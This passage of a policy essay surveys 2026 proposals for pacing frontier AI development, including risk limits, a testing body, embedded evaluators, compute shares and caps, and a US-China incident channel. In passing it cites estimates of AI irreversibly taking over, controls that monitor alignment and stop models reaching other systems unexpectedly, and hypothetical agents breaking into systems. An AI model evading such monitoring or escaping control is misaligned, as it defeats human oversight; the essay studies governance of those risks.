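| Embedded evaluators | Safety practices, incidents and alignment | A breach or an incident | Evaluators report to others, who act | Disclosure, and perhaps a slowdown |
| Minimum shares of compute | How a company uses its chips | The rule applies continuously | The government, with auditors | Less compute for improving capabilities |
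| International compute cap | Training compute | A run above the cap | Governments that sign a treaty | The run is illegal |
| Tradable allowances | Total compute used | Use beyond a company's allowance | A regulator | The company buys allowances or stops |
| Data centre moratorium | New construction | Congress passes the bill | Congress | Construction stops until new laws are in place |

### Monitoring and limiting total risk

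OpenAI has proposed a stronger role for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing institute. CAISI would evaluate frontier models and measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. The results could show the government when several developers are speeding up at once.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticizes OpenAI's blueprint for listing duties that must be carried out in sequence without stating their prerequisites. For example, developers can't publish comparable reports until somebody has decided what they should measure and how.

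The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed something closer to a limit on total risk. Its *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) sets out several ways for the US government to slow frontier AI. The most ambitious is a limit on the risk from each company. Several independent organisations would get the same access as the company's employees, estimate the chance that the company causes an existential catastrophe in a coming period, and combine their estimates into a weighted average. The government would require every company to keep that average below the limit.

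The group gives an example, which it stresses is highly uncertain, covering the period from when AI can fully automate coding to when it surpasses top human experts at almost every mental task. At full speed, this takes 1.5 years and carries a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over. Regulation could reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The group says that works out to roughly 1% per company per month with three frontier companies.

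The formula for dividing a risk limit gives nearly the same figure, 0.94%, if the three companies run equal and independent risks for 18 months. It also shows how quickly the limit could become wrong:

| Frontier companies | Length of the dangerous period | Total risk if each company runs 1% a month | Monthly limit needed for a 40% total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 months | 42% | 0.94% |
| 5 | 18 months | 60% | 0.57% |
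| 3 | 36 months | 66% | 0.47% |

If regulation doubled the length of the dangerous period and the monthly limit stayed at 1%, the total would be almost as high as the 75% that the group expects without regulation. A regulator would have to lower the limit whenever a company joined the frontier or the period grew longer.

Even the 40% target is very high, and few people would call it acceptable. The group contrasts its 1% figure with the US aviation standard, which allows a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Spread evenly over a month, 1% is about 14,000 times that rate. The target reflects what the group thinks the United States could achieve without China's cooperation.

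The limit would also depend on estimates that nobody can yet make well. AI Futures Project notes that METR's report on risks at several companies contains no numerical probabilities. It adds that companies would press assessors for low estimates and that a government could use a subjective assessment to punish a company it disliked. These are good reasons to collect the estimates and publish their ranges before attaching penalties to them.

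### A standards body that tests new models

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American body to test frontier models. His proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, models the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees US stockbrokers under federal supervision. The industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI.

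The body would choose and regularly update a set of benchmarks, and would treat any model that scored above certain thresholds as a frontier model. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, all frontier models, including foreign and open-weight ones, would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Testers would examine the models' cyber and biological capabilities and look for signs of deception.

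Under this plan the body would judge one model at a time, and a release could still pass because it added little to the models already available. But its staff would see several developers' unreleased models within months of one another. They could test whether two models do more damage together than separately, which no single developer can do. They could also compare each model with a fixed baseline and publish the accumulated increase. Hassabis doesn't propose either, but he says the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

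A test before release comes too late for some risks. A developer may use its best model in-house for months before then, and could lose control of it or have it stolen during that time. Hassabis encourages developers to keep strong internal cybersecurity and vet key staff, but the test wouldn't enforce either.

Fortune (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Securities and Exchange Commission would oversee the new body. The commission already oversees FINRA and is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to such organisations. That may make it a convenient choice, but financial regulators don't usually employ specialists in biological weapons or AI alignment. Hassabis proposes filling this gap by having federal agencies and the US National Laboratories help with the tests.

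The leading companies agree on much of this. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Amodei, Hassabis and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, all supported independent testing before release and a body that could restrict dangerous models, and all wanted the United States to set the terms. At that summer's G7 meeting, AI executives proposed setting standards jointly with governments. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the offer only if governments and civil society take part and the standards are binding.

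When the largest companies agree on strict tests, that can be a warning sign, since the tests may cost a newcomer proportionally more. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which would protect most start-ups and universities. A small company would still have to pay when it caught up with the leaders. The public could pay for its first test, or the testing body could charge developers according to their revenue.

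Hassabis told Axios that he wanted his proposed global AI watchdog to be working before the end of 2026 (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Under the accord that the White House reached with developers in September, each company instead hires its own auditor.

### Evaluators inside the companies

With both reports and tests before release, outsiders depend on what a company chooses to show them. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of independent evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Government supervisors sometimes work alongside bank staff in a similar arrangement.

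Evaluators with this access could have seen the weeks of warning signs before the Hugging Face breach. They could also check whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down. An organisation with staff in several companies could look for weaknesses the companies share.

Anthropic adopted this first of three steps without waiting for its rivals. In the second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

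Competition law may hinder the second step. US law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade, and a joint promise to delay products could look like one even if the companies made it for safety. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. A law that applied to every developer would largely avoid the problem, because obeying the same law doesn't require companies to make an agreement with one another.

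In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause certain work whenever a model fails. The other developers would learn of the failure and pause too, and all of them would resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. One company's discovery would protect the rest, which is valuable when models share a weakness. But if every model passed its own test, the scheme would not trigger a pause, however large the developers' combined growth.

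Amodei's second essay, in November, outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei presents these as a minimum and opposes a federal law that would broadly override state rules. Amodei still considers a complete stop unworkable and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

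A slowdown doesn't necessarily reduce total risk. Suppose each of five developers trains ten more generations of models, and each new generation carries an independent 1% chance of a disaster. The total chance of at least one disaster is 39.5% whether the ten generations take five years or ten, because the slower pace halves the number of new generations per year but not the number overall. If the developers use the extra time to halve the risk of each generation, the total falls to 22.2%. Amodei makes the same point when he says that companies must use the time well, especially for work on alignment.

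Critics doubt that the companies should be in charge of this. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but asks whether the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it proposes to slow, and an agreed slowdown could protect its lead.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that new rules would burden newcomers far more than established companies. It also questions the evaluators' independence, and says Anthropic will pay one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. A payment that large would raise concerns about any auditor, however honest its staff. A public agency could choose the evaluators and pay them from a levy on all developers, so that no evaluator depended on the company it was inspecting.

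### Building the means to slow down

*Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement published in July 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It argued that every company and country faces competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The statement eventually gathered 1,386 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and senior scientists at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

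The statement doesn't call for a pause or say what would trigger one. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signatories disagreed about what should come next. One Google employee thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but signed because a planned response would be better than panic. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted developers to begin designing the mechanisms themselves. OpenAI endorsed the general idea, saying in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the world may at some point need to pace AI's progress.

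Any mechanism for slowing AI development would have to verify the slowdown and bind every company at the same time (Fortune, 2026). A promise to stop training is difficult to check from outside because a data centre uses a lot of electricity whether it is training a new model or running existing ones for customers.

The AI Futures Project responded to the statement with some options. The simplest is a temporary ban on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only in-house. The government could enforce it by making companies use all their compute to serve customers. Algorithms for serving models would still improve, and companies might store up training data for later, but they couldn't train a new frontier model.

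A milder rule might require a company to spend at least 70% of its compute on outside customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. Since inspectors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, the group suggests making companies publish the results and most of the code from the safety share. If a company used this share to improve its models, its competitors could then copy the research.

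Auditors working inside the companies would check the figures, and a regulator would adjust the shares if capabilities grew too fast. The companies would also agree not to train on customers' data or buy data that other AI systems had generated. Otherwise a company could pay an outside firm to produce training data and call the computing "customer use".

Limiting capability research to a fixed share of a developer's compute slows its growth but doesn't stop it. If a developer now spends half its compute on this research, a 5% limit cuts the amount to a tenth of its current level. But if the developer's total compute triples every year, the 5% share will be as large as today's half in a little over two years. The number of developers could also grow. A regulator that wanted to hold the industry's capability research steady would have to keep lowering the share or limit the total.

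Another option, aimed at recursive self-improvement, would let developers use an AI model to help with AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then often get a model before its developer could use it to build the next one, the reverse of the usual order. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is similar in principle but about twenty times shorter. The rule would have the greatest effect if AI was dramatically speeding up research, and little effect otherwise.

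AI Futures Project thinks the US government could begin pacing with almost no preparation. It would have the government start pacing aggressively around the time AI can fully automate coding, which its members' median estimates place between 2027 and 2030. Until then, it recommends trying a smaller safety share of 5–20%, mainly to learn how to run the system.

### Caps on training compute

The strictest compute proposal is a draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. MIRI believes that superhuman AI built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition of countries that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². The countries would also have to place any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s under supervision.

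The cap of 10²⁴ operations is 500 times lower than the 5×10²⁶ used to train Grok 4, so it would stop frontier training almost everywhere. The limit on chips makes the cap harder to evade. Running at 30% of their maximum speed, 16 H100s would need more than three years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A larger hidden cluster could reach it sooner, so the coalition would also track where chips go.

This proposal would limit total risk from future training more directly than any of the others, because developers couldn't avoid it by dividing a dangerous capability among more companies. It wouldn't remove the risk from existing models. It would also give up many of AI's possible benefits, which most governments would probably accept only if they shared MIRI's view of the danger.

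Better algorithms gradually weaken any fixed cap. If training became three times as efficient every year, in less than six years a developer could match Grok 4 while staying within the 10²⁴ limit. MIRI's draft therefore restricts some AI research as well. This part of the treaty would be much harder to verify, because inspectors can count chips but research may need only a few people and a small computer. It could also intrude on a lot of legitimate science.

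A cap could also make a later race more dangerous. The AI Futures Project warns that companies might accumulate large numbers of chips for uses other than training during a long agreement. If the agreement collapsed, developers could turn all of them to training at once. A treaty that also limited chip production would reduce this danger but be harder to negotiate.

### Tradable compute allowances

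Tradable allowances would limit compute in the way some governments limit pollution. A regulator would set the industry's total compute for a year and divide it into allowances, which companies could buy and sell. A company that needed more compute than its allowances covered would have to buy spare allowances from another company. Trading would keep the total fixed while moving allowances to the companies that valued them most.

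The risk from AI compute, unlike the harm from carbon dioxide, depends heavily on who uses the allowances. Suppose five developers receive 3 units each, and a developer needs 10 to train a model capable of serious harm. If four of them each sell 2 units to the fifth, the buyer has 11 and can train such a model, even though the industry's total is still 15.

A limit on how many allowances one company may hold would prevent this, at least until algorithms improved. If training efficiency doubled every year, 3 units would be as effective after two years as 12 are today, and all five developers could cross the threshold without trading. The regulator would have to reduce the number of allowances each year to compensate, using an estimate of algorithmic progress that experts already dispute.

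The regulator's method of handing out the first allowances would affect competition. Giving them away in proportion to current use would reward the companies that had grown the most, and an auction would favour those with the most money. The regulator could set some aside for new developers, but existing developers would then have to shrink each time somebody used the reserve.

### A moratorium on new data centres

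In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act. It would halt construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI's dangers, safeguard jobs, and stop data centres from raising household electricity bills or harming the environment.

A regulator could easily check this, because a building site that needs a gigawatt of power is hard to hide. It would also slow the growth of every developer that depends on new American capacity, unlike a rule that applied only to models above a certain size.

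Even under a moratorium on data centre construction, the leading developers could keep growing for some time. The five largest used about half of the world's AI compute or less at the end of 2025, so they could in principle roughly double their share by outbidding other users. They could also rent data centres abroad, and a moratorium would not stop them from improving their algorithms or using existing chips to train a more dangerous model. It therefore addresses the speed of growth and affects risk only indirectly.

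The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. It would need to pass both chambers and get either the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto. If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, though its sponsors can reintroduce it. Local opposition may have a faster effect, as the pause in Texas showed.

### The US government's voluntary approach

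The Trump administration has so far preferred agreements with companies to binding rules. In May it cancelled the signing of an executive order on reviewing frontier models because Trump disliked the text. He told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead over China. Fortune (2026) reports that he later signed an order for voluntary cooperation between the government and developers.

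The government can still act forcefully without a general law. Fortune reported in July that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls. The magazine described the administration's restrictions on frontier models as having few rules and little transparency. This approach can stop one dangerous model quickly, but other developers can't tell what standard they have to meet.

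On 29 September, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House published an executive order on the same day. The vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*), but the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

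On 3 December officials met the six companies to set some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them:

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how it will introduce controls that monitor alignment and stop models from reaching other systems in unexpected ways |
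| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance |

Controls on unexpected access are an obvious response to the summer's breaches. They might have prevented some of them, and they address a weakness that several developers shared. But every milestone concerns a single company. If the six companies' auditors each use a different method, officials won't be able to add up or even compare the findings. If all six companies choose the same auditor, its mistakes will affect every result. The government could avoid both problems by setting a common reporting format and having someone other than the auditors check a sample of the audits.

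The accord also leaves out developers that didn't sign, including every Chinese company, so it would address only part of the risk even if all six signatories complied fully.

### Objections in Washington and Beijing

Trump's main objection to a slowdown is that China would catch up. He told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads by four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped completely. Catching up would take longer than the lead itself because Chinese developers learn from American models and methods, so a halt would slow them too.

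If that estimate is right, the United States could slow down for several months and speed up again if its lead became too small. It could use part of that time to protect its models from theft, since even a large lead helps little if another country can steal them. But the estimate is the group's judgement, and a government that relied on it would have to notice Chinese progress early enough to respond. Ilya Sutskever, the chief executive of the AI company Safe Superintelligence, wrote in his comment on the July statement that such measures work only if they are international.

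A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. The state-run *Global Times*, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. Amodei's essay gave Beijing some grounds for this reading, because it called for cooperation but also supported controls on exports to China.

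Commercial pressure works against a slowdown in both countries. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes the American companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would slow down only if it were sure the others wouldn't take advantage. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public in September, and AI stocks fell in the week after their leaders called for restraint. Companies that expect investors to punish caution have another reason to want a rule that applies to everyone.

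The US and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular exchange, which it called the Super Intelligence Dialogue and China's statement called the China–US AI Dialogue. The next exchange was due by November.

An incident channel could reduce the combined risk even without an agreement on speed. If an American developer's agents broke into a Chinese company's systems, a quick explanation might keep Beijing from mistaking an accident for an attack. Warnings about a new jailbreak or a stolen model could help developers in both countries, if each government trusted the other not to exploit the information first. The channel doesn't limit compute or capabilities, and neither government has agreed to let the other inspect its developers. A joint limit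 on total risk would need some form of inspection, because otherwise each side would have to trust the other's figures.
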